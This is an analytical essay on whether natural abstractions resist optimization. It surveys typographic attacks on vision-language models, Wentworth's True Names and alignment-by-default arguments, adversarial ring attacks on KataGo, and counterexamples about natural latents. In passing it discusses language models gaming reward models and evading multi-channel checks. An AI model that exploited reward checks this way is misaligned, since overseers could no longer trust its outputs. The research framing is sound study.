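Among 99 models of CLIP's general type, size made no noticeable difference, but training data did. One design scored between 68% and 92% with the writing visible, depending on its training data. Among systems that attach a large language model to an image reader, those with larger language models mostly did better.

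But an unrelated word on a sticky note is a fairly crude attack. In *QuISE*, Lu, Yin and Huang (2026) also tested models on misleading text that a vision-language model had written to suit each image. GPT-4.1-mini answered 99% of the questions correctly with handwritten notes, but only 55% with the tailored text. Three open models fell from 79–93% to 5–17%. The two tests use different images and questions, which may explain part of the gap. Still, a good score against arbitrary words is clearly weak evidence of robustness to text chosen to mislead.

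Lu and colleagues also found that the meaning of the text matters much more than its appearance. Two open models averaged 57% accuracy on a sample of attacked images. Blurring, rotating or otherwise restyling the text raised this to 65%, while deleting the text or changing its meaning raised it to 87%, close to the models' 89% on clean images.

The correct information often survives inside the model, as in the kitchen videos. In *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits*, Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026) looked for the parts of five CLIP models that respond mainly to writing. When they cut these parts off from the details of the image, average accuracy on one set of labelled objects rose from 46% to 82%, while accuracy on clean images fell by one percentage point.

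The same approach helped much less in larger systems. In *Towards Robustness against Typographic Attack with Training-free Concept Localization* (Liu, Ye and colleagues, 2026), seven models from the Qwen3-VL, InternVL3.5 and Gemma 3 families answered 44% to 70% of multiple-choice questions correctly when the images contained misleading text. Suppressing the text-reading parts of their image encoders raised accuracy by less than two percentage points. Either the method missed some of the relevant parts, or much of the models' reliance on text arises outside the image encoders.

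Video adds another kind of redundancy because the evidence is spread over many frames. But *VisualTrust* (2026) notes that a system sampling only some frames may catch a brief on-screen claim and miss much of the evidence against it.

### Disagreement as a warning

A detector doesn't have to resolve every disagreement between its channels. If eight thermometers read about 20 °C and a ninth reads 110 °C, the detector can raise an alarm or ignore the ninth reading.

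Yang and colleagues built a defence of this kind. They trained an extra network to identify which of the three inputs, if any, was inconsistent with the others, so that it could be excluded. Accuracy at recognising kitchen actions under attack rose from zero to between 17% and 22%, even though the attacks were designed with full knowledge of the defence. In a driving task, altering one input cut the original network's car-detection score from 94 to below 15. With the defence, the score stayed between 85 and 90.

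The defence worked better where the inputs had more in common. In the driving task, which combined a photograph with two depth maps, the extra network correctly identified the altered input at least 93% of the time. In the kitchen videos the figure was 73% to 89%, and the network also misjudged a third of the clean examples. Sound and movement can fail to match even when neither has been altered, which makes an altered input harder to spot. Redundancy helped here, but only after the researchers had trained the network to compare its channels.

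Models without such training often miss the conflict. *SIGNPOST-Bench* (2026), which tests models on street scenes and other photographs with misleading text, reports that Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 35% of the altered images as inconsistent and GPT-4o-mini flagged 14%. Both are older models, and the benchmark has not established how far the result extends to others.

Checks can also discard useful evidence. The defence in *QuISE* makes two copies, replaces the suspicious text in each with different irrelevant words, and accepts a new answer only if both copies lead to it. It corrected 68% to 75% of the errors the attacks had caused and spoiled about 1% of the answers that had been right. But when the question was about the text itself, one model kept only 40% of its normal score if Lu and colleagues used a single edited copy, and 80% if they required two copies to agree.

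An alarm also changes which strategies earn reward. If a program loses its reward whenever the thermometers disagree, it can keep the reward by heating all nine equally. This is harder than heating one, so the alarm does help, but agreement then no longer shows that the hall is warm. The alarm may also reject good outcomes that look odd, such as a healthy wood with no leaves in January.

### When one cause drives every channel

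All of this assumes that corrupting nine channels takes nine separate actions. If the thermometers hang on the same wall, one heater behind it can raise all their readings. The readings will agree, and the median and even the minimum will rise.

For random errors, there is a standard way to correct the count. If $n$ channels have equal error variance and each pair of errors has correlation $\rho$, their mean is only as accurate as the mean of

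$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

independent channels. With nine channels and a correlation of 0.5, this is 1.8. No number of additional channels can raise it above 2. (Averaging several learners has the same weakness if they make the same mistakes.)

The correction can still greatly overestimate protection against deliberate corruption. Thermometers on nine different walls may have independent errors for years, so that $\rho$ is zero and the formula counts nine channels. But if they all report to the same computer, someone who can edit its records controls every reading. Protection depends on the smallest number of separate actions that would corrupt enough channels to change the result, and past data may not reveal that number.

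This is a serious limitation for image classifiers. The colour, texture and outline of a tree are separate cues, but they all reach the network through the same pixels, so a search that can change any pixel can change all three at once. Separate sensors are better, but one cause may still disrupt several of them. In the driving task of Yang and colleagues, two of the three inputs, the photograph and one of the depth maps, come from cameras, so dazzling light could spoil both.

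Text has the same problem. A language model controls the tone, level of detail, stated reasons and citations in its answer, so a reward model that checks all of these is checking features that the language model can adjust together. Looking up whether a cited document exists adds a channel that the language model can't change just by choosing different words.

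## Why expect concepts that many learners find to hold up under optimization?

If very different minds and networks all learn the concept of a tree, that concept presumably comes from the world and not from the quirks of any one learner. An optimizer should then find fewer quirks to exploit. Wentworth developed this argument from convergence in two essays, one about mathematical definitions that survive heavy optimization and the other about networks that learn the right concept before anyone tries to make them pursue it.

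### True Names

*Why Agent Foundations?* argues that some measures are more than imperfect proxies and can hold up under pressure, though many people conclude from Goodhart's law that every measure will eventually fail. It gives an example from electronics. Engineers want to stop a device from leaking its internal signals by radio, so they make sure the leaked radio signal has zero correlation with the internal ones. An adversary still recovers information by using more complicated statistics, which correlation does not capture. If the engineers had instead ensured zero mutual information, the radio signal would have revealed nothing about the internal signals, however hard the adversary tried.

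A small case shows the difference. Suppose the internal signal $S$ takes the values −2, −1, 1 and 2 equally often, and the device leaks $L = S^2$. The correlation is zero because the positive and negative values cancel. But a leak of 4 reveals that $S$ is either 2 or −2, which is one of the two bits needed to specify it. Mutual information picks this up:

$$I(S; L) \;=\; \sum_{s,\,l} P(s,l)\, \log_2 \frac{P(s,l)}{P(s)\,P(l)} \;=\; 1 \text{ bit}.$$

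This quantity is zero only if $S$ and $L$ are independent. In that case, $I(S; g(L)) \le I(S; L) = 0$ for any processing $g$ that an adversary might apply to the leak, so searching longer for a better $g$ can't help.

Wentworth calls a formulation this robust the "True Name" of a concept. He argues that True Names should be easy to recognise, because they are "exactly the things which show up all over the place". Someone could extract the same formulation from many different instances of a concept. Different learners see different instances, so a formulation that they all reach has probably held up through many changes of circumstance.

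But correlation also appears in many places. For two jointly normal signals with correlation $\rho$, the mutual information is $-\tfrac{1}{2}\log_2(1-\rho^2)$, which is zero exactly when the correlation is zero. Learners who had seen only such signals could all adopt zero correlation as their definition of a secure device, and they would all be wrong about the device that leaks $S^2$. Agreement is therefore much better evidence when the learners have seen cases where the competing definitions lead to different answers.

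Wentworth's "acid test" for a True Name requires more than many learners finding the same concept. It requires showing, by both proof and experiment, that whatever satisfies the definition also has the other properties people expect of the concept. For example, one could define force by how far a spring stretches. The main reason to trust this definition in new situations is that force measured this way equals mass times acceleration in a huge range of experiments. Wentworth also lists temperature, pressure and probability as vague intuitions that eventually got robust definitions. Nobody has a comparable definition of a tree, and one reader asked what the True Name of a crab or a ghost would be.

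Another reader, who mostly agreed with the essay, thought robustness to optimization follows from being a True Name but does not define one, just as being hard to push does not define inertia. Wentworth largely agreed, though he thought robustness might be a sufficient condition. If the reader is right, a learned concept that has survived a hundred attacks has passed a useful test, but nobody has yet explained why it survived or whether it would survive the next one.

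### Can anyone confirm a zero?

The example also drew objections. One reader pointed out that no finite sample can confirm zero mutual information. Two fair coins, each flipped three times, might both come up heads, heads, tails. The coins are independent, but an estimate from these flips gives 0.92 bits of mutual information. Exactly zero mutual information probably never occurs in the physical world, since gravity alone links any two objects.

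Wentworth first replied with the $2e$ bound on what an approximate proxy can lose. He later compared the problem to infinite loops. No general method can determine whether an arbitrary program will halt, but programmers can still write programs that do. Likewise, engineers can design a device for near-zero leakage even if they can't measure the leakage of an arbitrary device. Someone else suggested that a thick enough lead wall would work, if "zero" means zero within some tolerance and no intelligent and resourceful adversary is involved.

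Near-zero leakage gives a guarantee. If the radio signal carries at most $\epsilon$ nats of information about a secret, no strategy can raise the chance of guessing the secret by more than $\sqrt{\epsilon/2}$. For a leak of 0.0001 bits, this is 0.6 percentage points. But leaks add up, and a device that leaks this much every second could reveal a 128-bit key in as little as 15 days.

The comparison with programming works less well for learned concepts. Engineers know why lead blocks radio waves, whereas a tree detector is learned in training, and researchers mostly judge it by testing it on samples. They can inspect every weight, but they can rarely prove much about how a large network behaves on all inputs.

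Even if the mutual information between the key and the radio signal is exactly zero, the key may not be safe. Suppose a key bit $K$ and the device's electricity use $E$ are independent and random, and the radio signal $L$ is 1 when they differ and 0 when they match. The signal alone reveals nothing about the key, but someone who also reads the electricity meter can work out the key. The engineers should have required $I(K; L, E) = 0$. A reader raised this case against Wentworth's claim that the adversary would learn nothing. It shows that a True Name protects only against the observations its user thought to include.

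### Learning the concept first

*Alignment By Default*, from 2020, applies the idea of convergence to neural networks. A simulation of every molecule in a forest would contain the trees, but the user would still have to work out which molecules belong to a tree. Wentworth thinks networks have something as simple as the tree direction because they can't pass around information about every molecule, so they keep a summary of whatever matters far away. "Tree" is one such summary, and he thought human values might be represented in a similarly simple way.

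A later stage of training then has to select the concept. Suppose developers train the network further on people's judgements of what is good. These judgements contain mistakes, so fitting them perfectly would require a model of how people judge, including their mistakes. But if the network already has a simple representation of real human values, it can score well by using that as "a proxy for our proxy", where our proxy is the judgements.

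This requires data whose judgements are good enough to single out human values, but bad enough that the network doesn't learn how people produced them. Wentworth grants that there may be no level of quality that meets both conditions.

A simplified calculation shows what determines how much data a learner needs before it abandons the intended concept. Suppose the judgements systematically depart from the concept in 1% of cases, and modelling these departures takes 1,000 bits more than reusing the concept. An ideal learner, which weighs simplicity against fit, switches to the more complicated model once the data provide 1,000 bits of evidence for it. With no other noise, each judgement provides about 0.08 bits, so the learner switches after about 12,000 judgements. If random slips also flip 20% of the judgements, each one provides only about 0.012 bits, and the learner switches after about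 84,000. Noise therefore delays the switch, but enough data will still cause it.

Wentworth put numbers on the argument:

- He gave about a 70% chance that a broad class of systems trained for prediction would end up with a simple representation of human values.
- If they did, he gave a 10–20% chance that this path would produce an aligned system. The failure he considered most likely was that developers would keep whichever systems looked aligned.
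- He gave the whole path about a 10% chance of working in the short term, and perhaps half that in the long term, when the first aligned system would have to help align its successors.

The first two estimates multiply to 7–14%, which fits the third.

He later complained that almost everyone he had talked to about the essay had missed the distinction between the things people care about and human values themselves. He was fairly confident, elsewhere saying 85% or more, that the things people care about, such as trees, cars and other people, are natural abstractions. He was much less confident that human values are, since they vary more between cultures than the concept of a tree does. That doubt considerably weakens the case for alignment by default, but not the argument that a network will learn the right concept of a tree.

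### Are natural abstractions sparse?

Flawed data can select the right concept only if no slightly wrong concept fits better. When a reader asked why the network wouldn't have learned many concepts closer to the proxy, Wentworth answered in the comments that "natural abstraction space is quite discrete", meaning that a natural abstraction usually has few others very close to it. He added that this was not obvious and he wasn't ready to write up a full explanation.

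The argument from convergence depends heavily on this premise. In another comment, Wentworth considered the possibility that a system trained to pursue some goal ends up pursuing a rough approximation of it. He thought this much less likely when the goal is a natural abstraction, because many kinds of predictive system learn a basically correct version of it. That follows only if the approximation is not also easy to learn.

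Error-correcting codes use sparsity in the same way. Suppose any two concepts available to the learner differ on at least a fraction $\gamma$ of cases, and the data differ from the intended concept on a fraction $\delta$. The data must then differ from every other concept on at least $\gamma - \delta$ of cases. If $\delta < \gamma/2$, the intended concept fits the data best, so the learner recovers it exactly. With errors in 1% of cases, this works as long as every other concept differs from the intended one on more than 2%.

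The main evidence for sparsity is how few examples people need to learn a concept. A reviewer of *Alignment By Default* imagined a stranger who shares no language with us pointing at two power outlets in turn. Anyone would assume the stranger means power outlets, not places to avoid touching with a screwdriver. Jenner and colleagues note that someone who has never seen snow can learn the concept from very few examples. Since $k$ yes-or-no answers can distinguish at most $2^k$ concepts, five answers can single out a concept only from a list of 32 or fewer. People must therefore start with a short list of likely meanings, and their lists must largely match.

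But people have similar brains, so this doesn't show that a network's list would match theirs. It also tells us little about unusual cases, because two people who agree about every outlet they encounter may still disagree about a realistic sticker of one.

The calculation with $\gamma$ has the same limitation, because $\gamma$ measures disagreement only on the kinds of cases in the data. If two concepts agree on every photograph but disagree about static, then $\gamma$ is zero for photographs, and no number of labelled photographs can separate them. Resistance to Goodhart's law therefore requires a stronger form of sparsity, in which near-copies, concepts that agree only on ordinary inputs, are rare. One can test this by checking whether independently trained networks' concepts of a tree, if they agree on ordinary inputs, also agree on unusual and optimized ones.

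One reader predicted instead that two networks trained on different data would often disagree about whether logs, saplings, petrified trees and sparkly plastic Christmas trees count as trees. Some Go programs beat the best human players but misjudge certain rare positions, which is also evidence against sparsity.

Others doubted that natural abstractions are discrete. The reviewer who mentioned power outlets thought that naturalness comes in degrees. People can form the concept "head or thumb but not any other body part", although they would hardly ever think of it, and many concepts could fall between that one and "tree" in naturalness. The reviewer also argued that what a learner finds depends on its built-in biases, such as an expectation that patterns recur and are localized in space. Jenner and colleagues describe abstractions as only approximately discrete. Learners with different values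 or environments may need slightly different abstractions, but the differences should be too small for neighbouring abstractions to blend together.

In *One problem with natural abstractions is there's too many of them* (2022), Charlie Steiner argued that people call several different concepts "human values". If one is natural, it seems just as plausible that nearly all are, and they could even form a continuum. Developers would then have to choose their examples much more carefully. Wentworth himself later argued, in *Human Values ≠ Goodness* (2025), that human values and goodness don't match.

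*Contra Steiner on Too Many Natural Abstractions* argues that some abstractions are more natural than others and that AI systems will use the most natural version, a view its author calls "unconfident". For human values, the author guesses that this version would be a minimal summary, which he or she thinks would be safe to optimize, rather than the set of values people would be happy to see optimized. A commenter replied that this sounded like the problem Steiner had described. The essay may explain which concept a network learns, but the commenter is right that it doesn't show this is the concept the developers want.

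When a reader asked whether the sparsity of natural abstractions near human values would prevent the usual problems with optimization, Wentworth replied, "Basically, yes." But he added that the whole strategy fails if training reaches the true optimum of its objective, because the network would then fit the flawed judgements instead of human values. Human values may be the best available proxy for those judgements only while optimization is weak or data are too scarce to tell the two apart.

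### The debate since 2025

In their 2025 research update, *The Plan*, Wentworth and Lorell described natural latents as a foothold on the problem and said their main focus had shifted to finding the next foothold. Their standard example of convergence is still a gas. Because of chaos, a human, an alien and a superintelligence would all be left with the same few quantities useful for prediction.

In the update, Wentworth and Lorell are more cautious about what happens inside learners. They write that we can learn a lot from natural latents about which information a system has to pass around, but much less about how to represent it. They also say that how networks come to represent the structure of their environment is a wide-open question. Sparsity is partly a claim about representation, so the theory still doesn't explain why a learner would settle on one version of a concept rather than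 a similar one.

Several readers of the update doubted that the theory would extend from gases to values. One argued that concepts such as love and humour depend on a mind's architecture, so they may be natural for people but not for an AI. Another compared looking for a formula for good concepts to looking for a formula for a strong economy, which depends on very many ideas.

The second critic also questioned whether anyone could make a mind pursue a chosen concept, even a perfectly clear one. A defender of the idea replied that people can plan for a hypothetical goal almost as well as for their own, which suggests that the ability to plan is separate from the goals. The critic accepted this for a ten-minute task, but argued that someone edited to spend fifty years on a desert island working on one mathematical problem would eventually ask why, because solving the problem would take the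 same open-ended curiosity that leads to that question.

Joe Carlsmith is more optimistic about this step. In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* (2025), he grants that a system can understand a concept without being motivated by it, but he thinks a concept is more likely to shape a system's motivations if the system acquires it early. Evolution could not have aimed human motivations directly at genetic fitness, because people had no such concept until recently. AI systems will plausibly have concepts like honesty and helpfulness much earlier in their development. This makes it more plausible that training can select a concept the system already has, but the system's version of honesty may still contain errors that a search could exploit.

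A newer case for alignment by default relies on behaviour instead of natural abstractions. In *Alignment will happen by default. What's next?*, agarriga argues that current language models are "really nice and somewhat naive", contrary to the classic prediction that optimizing a proxy would give them values people don't share. Such behaviour is some evidence that training can instil roughly the intended motivations. But a model can behave well in ordinary use and still have a concept of niceness that fails under strong optimization.

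## Do learners find the natural concept or a close imitation of it?

If natural abstractions are sparse, a learner that comes very close to the right concept has usually found it. Go is a good test of this because its rules define the right concept and programs get enormous amounts of practice.

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on the points of a grid. Stones of one colour that touch along the lines form a group, and the empty points next to a group are its liberties. A player captures a group by filling its last liberty, so a group with four liberties is four moves from capture. A group that encloses two separate empty points, called eyes, is safe because the opponent can't fill both at once. A group can also form a ring around enemy stones, which researchers call a cyclic group. The same rules apply to cyclic groups as to other groups.

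### An opponent trained against one program

KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, uses a neural network to suggest moves and estimate the chance of winning, and combines this with a search through possible continuations. Researchers measure the size of the search in visits, roughly the number of positions the program examines before each move.

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained an adversary program to beat KataGo. The adversary started from a random network and played against a frozen copy of KataGo. It learned only from its own moves, so that it would exploit KataGo rather than copy it. It couldn't read KataGo's weights, but it could run KataGo's network on any position to predict the reply. It first faced weak early versions, then stronger ones, and finally versions that searched more.

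The first adversary tricked KataGo into passing too early, which worked only when KataGo searched little or not at all. Wang and colleagues blocked the trick and trained a second adversary, using about 14% as much computing power as KataGo's own training. This one learned to let KataGo surround a small group of the adversary's stones, then surround KataGo's ring of stones in turn and capture it. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture.

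This adversary won 97.3% of 1,000 games against KataGo at 4,096 visits, a setting at which KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players. It still won 72% of 50 games when KataGo used ten million visits, which take over an hour per move on good consumer hardware. The adversary loses to amateurs, so it beats KataGo by exploiting a particular flaw rather than by playing well.

The flaw rarely matters in ordinary play. David Wu, who created KataGo, estimated that large rings that are not already safe arise naturally in fewer than 0.1% of games, but the adversary learned to build them deliberately.

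Kellin Pelrine, one of the researchers and a strong amateur player, studied the adversary's games and then also beat a top-ranked KataGo bot, winning more than 90% of games without help from a computer. Pelrine even won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, a lead that would normally make a professional unbeatable.

### The same mistake in other programs

Without further training, the adversary also beat two other superhuman programs, Leela Zero in 6.1% of games and ELF OpenGo in 3.5%. These rates are low, but the adversary was choosing its moves as if it were still playing KataGo. A player who loses to amateurs should almost never beat such programs. One of the researchers calculated that a 3.5% win rate against the top human player would put someone among the world's best 250.

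Wu also gave ring positions directly to Leela Zero, ELF and MiniGo, and found that all three misjudged them badly. Pelrine beat Leela Zero by hand, and other players have used the strategy against FineArt and Sai.

This counts against the argument from convergence, because several separately trained networks converged on a flawed version of the concept. Averaging their judgements wouldn't remove the error, since they all share it. However, these programs are less independent than they look, because they all learn in roughly the same way, by playing against themselves.

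### Attempts at a repair

In December 2022, KataGo's developers set 0.08% of its training games to start from ring positions. By May 2023, the original adversary won none of 50 games against a new network that used only 32 visits. But after Wang and colleagues trained the adversary further, it won 47% of games against the same network at 4,096 visits, again with rings.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, attacked later versions of KataGo and tried two more defences. One was nine rounds of alternately training an attacker and a defender. The other replaced KataGo's convolutional network, in which each layer passes information only between nearby points, with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly. In each case they trained new attackers, and these used rings:

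| Defended program | Attacker | Defender's visits per move | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | Retrained | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Retrained | 65,536 | 56% |
| Program after nine rounds | Last of the series | 65,536 | 42% |
| Program after nine rounds | Separately trained | 512 | 81% |
| Program after nine rounds | Separately trained | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | Retrained | 65,536 | 78% |

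The defences made attacks harder. *Adversarial policies in Go*, the project's website, reports that the win rate of the attack on the December 2023 network drops from 65% to 27% when KataGo uses 65,536 visits. The nine-round program lost only a few percent of games to attackers it had already trained against. But the separately trained attacker beat it 81% of the time at 512 visits and needed less than 5% of the computing power spent on the defender.

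To a human player, the new rings differ only subtly from the old ones and are no harder to handle. In a comment on *Beyond the Board*, a summary of the defence study, KataGo's developer explained the program's trouble with the new rings. Ring fights vary in the size of the ring, its eyes, the state of the stones inside and much else. Ten such properties with two options each would already give 1,024 kinds of fight. Self-play covers ordinary fights well, but too little of what the network learns from them carries over to rings.

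Tseng and colleagues also found an attack that doesn't use rings, which beat the December 2023 network in 91% of games at 512 visits. KataGo gives away two stones as if it could capture one back, but a rule against repeating an earlier position forbids the recapture. The network receives an input that marks such forbidden moves, but KataGo's developer found that the network's predictions in these positions don't change when the repetition rule changes. The same shape is harmless in most games, so the network seems to have learned to treat it as always harmless.

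### Go programs in 2025 and 2026

KataGo has become stronger since these studies, and the strongest network on its site is now a transformer. Its official release first supported transformers in July 2026, and according to its update log, training with them was going well by September. The log reports playing strength but not resistance to ring attacks.

Earlier results are mixed. The transformer that Tseng and colleagues trained was weaker than KataGo and still lost to rings. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2024) combined transformer and convolutional layers and tested the network on positions from 24 of the adversary's games. The chance of a successful attack fell from 70% to 24%. However, these were fixed positions, and a newly trained attacker might do better.

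Like rings, very large boards are unfamiliar to KataGo and cause it trouble. Go has the same rules on a board of any size, but KataGo's official networks "start to behave nonsensically" on boards more than 30 points wide, according to KataGo's *Extra Networks*. A contributor spent months training a network on large boards, and by May 2025 it beat the official networks on those boards almost every time.

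In July 2026 Shin Jin-seo, the top-ranked human player, beat KataGo 2–1 with a two-stone handicap. 信報財經新聞's *AI大戰丨圍棋世一逆轉擊敗AI KataGo 奪逾百萬獎金* (2026), a Hong Kong newspaper report, describes the deciding game as a contest over territory without fierce fighting. KataGo had 20 seconds per move, while Shin had five hours. The match is some evidence of KataGo's ordinary strength but little evidence of how it handles rings. Wu's earlier description of strong Go programs in Scientific American as "superhuman on average" but not "superhuman in the worst cases" still seems fair.

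### Two ways to count liberties

Wu has proposed an explanation for the weakness. In a convolutional network, information about a distant stone has to travel step by step from neighbour to neighbour. An easy way to count liberties is for each stone to tell the next one how many liberties lie behind it. Let $e(t)$ be the number of empty points next to stone $t$. The message from $t$ to its neighbour $s$ is then

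$$m(t \to s) \;=\; e(t) + \sum_{r \neq s} m(r \to t),$$

where $r$ runs over the other stones of the group that touch $t$. Stone $s$ adds up the messages from all its neighbours, plus its own liberties.

This gives the right answer for a group that branches but never closes, because there is only one route between any two of its stones. (An empty point that touches two stones of the group needs a small correction, which the example below avoids.) In a ring, the messages go round and count the same liberties again. Here is a black ring on a 7×7 board, with dots for empty points:

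```
○ ○ ○ ○ ○ ○ ○
○ ● ● ● ● ● ○
○ ● ○ · ○ ● ○
· ● ○ ○ ○ ● ·
○ ● ○ ○ ○ ● ○
○ ● ● ● ● ● ○
○ ○ ○ · ○ ○ ○
```

The ring has 16 stones and four liberties, one on each side. If we replace its top-left stone with a white one, the remaining 15 black stones form an open chain, and 14 steps of message passing are enough to give every stone the correct count of four. If we put the black stone back and again allow 14 steps, the count at the bottom-right stone is eight. Sixteen more steps take the messages round once more in both directions and raise the count to 16. A program that counts this way would treat the ring as safe and play elsewhere.

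A correct method would keep a list of the points it has already counted. That takes extra memory, and in ordinary games it almost never changes the answer.

This is a hypothesis about KataGo that nobody has verified by examining its weights. Wu thought it more than 70% likely that the hypothesis is qualitatively right, or at least the broader idea that the network's design and the shortage of rings cause the misjudgement. Wu's best evidence is that the misjudgement usually disappears when an edit to the position breaks the ring but leaves the inner stones surrounded, as in the example.

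Other evidence suggests the explanation is incomplete. According to Wu's *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (2019), the network's inputs mark every stone whose group has exactly one, two or three liberties, so KataGo only has to work out larger counts. If miscounting were the whole problem, its confidence should usually drop once a ring is down to three liberties, yet it often stays high until one move before the capture. The network may also misjudge eyes, or fail to use the correct count. The transformer also loses, so the weakness doesn't require a convolutional network, though a transformer could learn a similar shortcut.

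Researchers have looked inside the networks but haven't settled the question. Wang and colleagues compared positions that differed by a single stone, which either completed a ring or left it open. A few channels in layer 26 of KataGo's network responded very differently to the two positions, while earlier layers showed no comparable pattern. Training on ring positions changed the same channels in much the same way as breaking the ring did. This identifies where to look, but not what the channels compute. A researcher who had examined Leela Zero said that another group studied a problem related to liberty counting and "didn't get very far".

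A commenter on *Inside the Mind of a Superhuman Go Model*, an analysis of Leela Zero, points out that experts rely on a looser idea of "fighting liberties". A network might therefore learn many rules of thumb instead of one way of counting. The commenter recommends studying eyes first, because a program only has to count to two.

### What Go shows about natural abstractions

The forum post *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* presents the attack as a point against the natural abstraction hypothesis. Its author had been certain that strong programs would robustly learn concepts as basic as liberties and living groups. A commenter argued that liberties are about as clear as a concept can be, yet KataGo learned something that matches them almost everywhere in normal play and fails where an opponent can exploit the difference.

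This counts against the strong form of sparsity that resistance to Goodhart's law needs, in which near-copies are rare. The post's author added that one or two bugs would be much less worrying than an endless supply. The defence study has since made an endless supply more plausible, at least for rings.

One reply in the thread is that both ways of counting are simple. The true concept is simpler to define, while the recursive count is simpler to compute because it doesn't need to remember where it has already counted. Small differences in how easily a network learns each one could then outweigh the effect of the few games in which the two counts differ. This explains the failure, but it also means that a natural concept can have a close imitation that some learners find easier. People may avoid the imitation partly because they learn the definition of a liberty along with the rules.

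A second defence of natural abstractions is that KataGo had too little data on rings, which are rare. When its developers added ring positions to a few tenths of a percent of training games, its predictions for many of these positions changed dramatically within two months. But under this defence, learners converge on the natural concept only in cases that are common in training, and a strong search looks for the rare ones.

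Another commenter agreed that the result weakens the hypothesis but thought KataGo had almost learned the natural concept, and that training for robustness could bring it closer. They conceded that designers would have to aim for this explicitly, and later became less sure of the whole reply. Tseng and colleagues also think training against a large enough collection of attacks might work, since defending against any fixed attack takes little computing power. In the nine-round experiment, finding attacks took 18 times as much computing power as defending against them. Go also makes this kind of repair unusually easy, because the final score shows who won however strange the position, while someone training a network to recognise honest answers has no equivalent check.

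One reader drew the opposite lesson from the attack, seeing the adversary's training as a further round of abstraction, this time over KataGo's errors. The adversary found a strategy general enough that people can describe it in terms of surrounded groups and races to capture, and use it against several programs. That suggests the errors have a natural structure of their own, which makes them easier for researchers to understand but also easier for an opponent to reuse.

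## Does a natural latent stay natural when optimization changes the world?

KataGo lost because an adversary steered games into positions that hardly ever arise. Natural latents are vulnerable to the same kind of attack, because both of the conditions that define them are averages. Written out, the redundancy error of Wentworth and Lorell is the average number of bits that one part fails to reveal:

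$$H(\Lambda \mid X_2) \;=\; \mathbb{E}\big[-\log_2 P(\Lambda \mid X_2)\big].$$

A case with probability $p$ in which $b$ bits are missing adds only $p \times b$ to this average. Suppose redundancy fails by 1,000 bits in an event with probability $2^{-40}$, or about one in a trillion. The event then adds

$$2^{-40} \times 1000 \;\approx\; 9 \times 10^{-10} \text{ bits},$$

or about a billionth of a bit. The median in the coin example had a redundancy error of 0.058 bits, so by this measure a latent with no other flaw would be over 60 million times better.

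Suppose the event happens only when forty independent switches are all on, and each is on half the time. Someone drawing outcomes at random would need about a trillion draws to see it. But if a program acts on the world and each switch raises its score a little, it can turn them on one by one and reach the event in forty actions, which is an extremal failure.

Best-of-$n$ sampling can multiply the redundancy error by at most $n$, because keeping the best of $n$ draws can't make any outcome more than $n$ times as likely as before. A latent with an error of 0.00001 bits still has an error of at most 0.01 bits after the best of a thousand draws. For the coin example, the same bound is 58 bits, which is useless for a median that contains only about one bit. *A Robust Natural Latent Over A Mixed Distribution Is Natural* (2024) proves a similar rule for a world that mixes several regimes. If one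 regime makes up a share $\alpha$ of all cases, the redundancy error within it is at most the overall error divided by $\alpha$. With a share of $2^{-40}$ and an overall error of a billionth of a bit, the bound is about 1,000 bits.

### Selection can destroy mediation

Mediation is more fragile because selection can destroy it without relying on a rare flaw. In the coin example, the bias mediates exactly between Carol's two batches of 1,000 flips, and the batch medians match about 98% of the time.

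Now suppose Carol flips two such batches for each of many thousands of coins and keeps only the records with exactly 1,000 heads in total. One record in 2,001 qualifies, so the selection is weak, about 11 bits. But in every record she keeps, the number of heads in the second batch is 1,000 minus the number in the first. Even someone who knows the bias can therefore learn the second number from the first, and the mediation error rises from zero to about 5.5 bits. The medians now point in opposite directions in 96% of the records she keeps, and in the rest each batch splits evenly.

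Carol created a new dependence between the batches without changing the coins, because she selected on a quantity that depends on both batches. Selecting for most goals has the same effect. A program that looks for the best overall result will accept a weak first half if the second half makes up for it, so the halves become related in a way that the old latent does not explain.

### The tiny-mixtures counterexample

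The guarantee that natural latents translate between agents assumes that the agents assign the same probabilities to everything they observe. Wentworth and Lorell hoped to show that agents with similar probability distributions must have similar natural latents, but *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* (2024) presents a counterexample.

A sender puts a file of a million random bits, $X_1$, into a cable, and a million bits, $X_2$, come out at the other end. If the cable works, $X_2$ is a copy of $X_1$. If it is broken, $X_2$ is random noise unrelated to $X_1$. Call these two distributions $W$ and $B$. Alice is almost sure that the cable works, and Bob is almost sure that it is broken:

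$$P_{\text{Alice}} = (1 - 2^{-50})\,W + 2^{-50}\,B, \qquad P_{\text{Bob}} = 2^{-50}\,W + (1 - 2^{-50})\,B.$$

Alice can use the file itself, $\Lambda = X_1$, as a latent. It mediates exactly, because knowing $X_1$ leaves nothing about $X_1$ to explain. It is also redundant, except in the one case in $2^{50}$ where the output reveals none of the million bits, which adds about $2^{-50} \times 10^6$ bits to the error, again about a billionth of a bit.

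Bob sees two unrelated strings, so he can use a constant as his latent. A constant is perfectly redundant. It leaves unexplained only the slight dependence between the strings due to the small chance that the cable works, and that dependence is also about a billionth of a bit. Both latents are therefore natural to an excellent approximation, but Alice's contains a million bits and Bob's contains none.

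The two distributions are close in KL divergence, which is about 50 bits in either direction. Alice's divergence from Bob is about 50 bits because her cable nearly always delivers a matching pair, and Bob's probability for that pair is $2^{50}$ times smaller than hers. With a file of $N$ bits and a mixing probability of $2^{-M}$, the divergence is about $M$ bits, each latent has an error of about $N \times 2^{-M}$ bits, and the latents differ by $N$ bits. If $N$ grows, and $M$ grows just enough to keep the errors small, the ratio of the gap between the latents to the divergence grows without limit, so no bound on the gap can be proportional to the divergence.

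Fifty bits is small compared with a million, but Alice and Bob hardly agree in the everyday sense. Checking both ends of the cable once would almost certainly show who is right.

The example is more worrying for a system that acts than for two people who only watch, because an event's probability under passive observation is a poor guide to how hard it is to bring about on purpose. Alice thinks a broken cable is about as likely as fifty heads in a row, but anyone with scissors could easily cut it.

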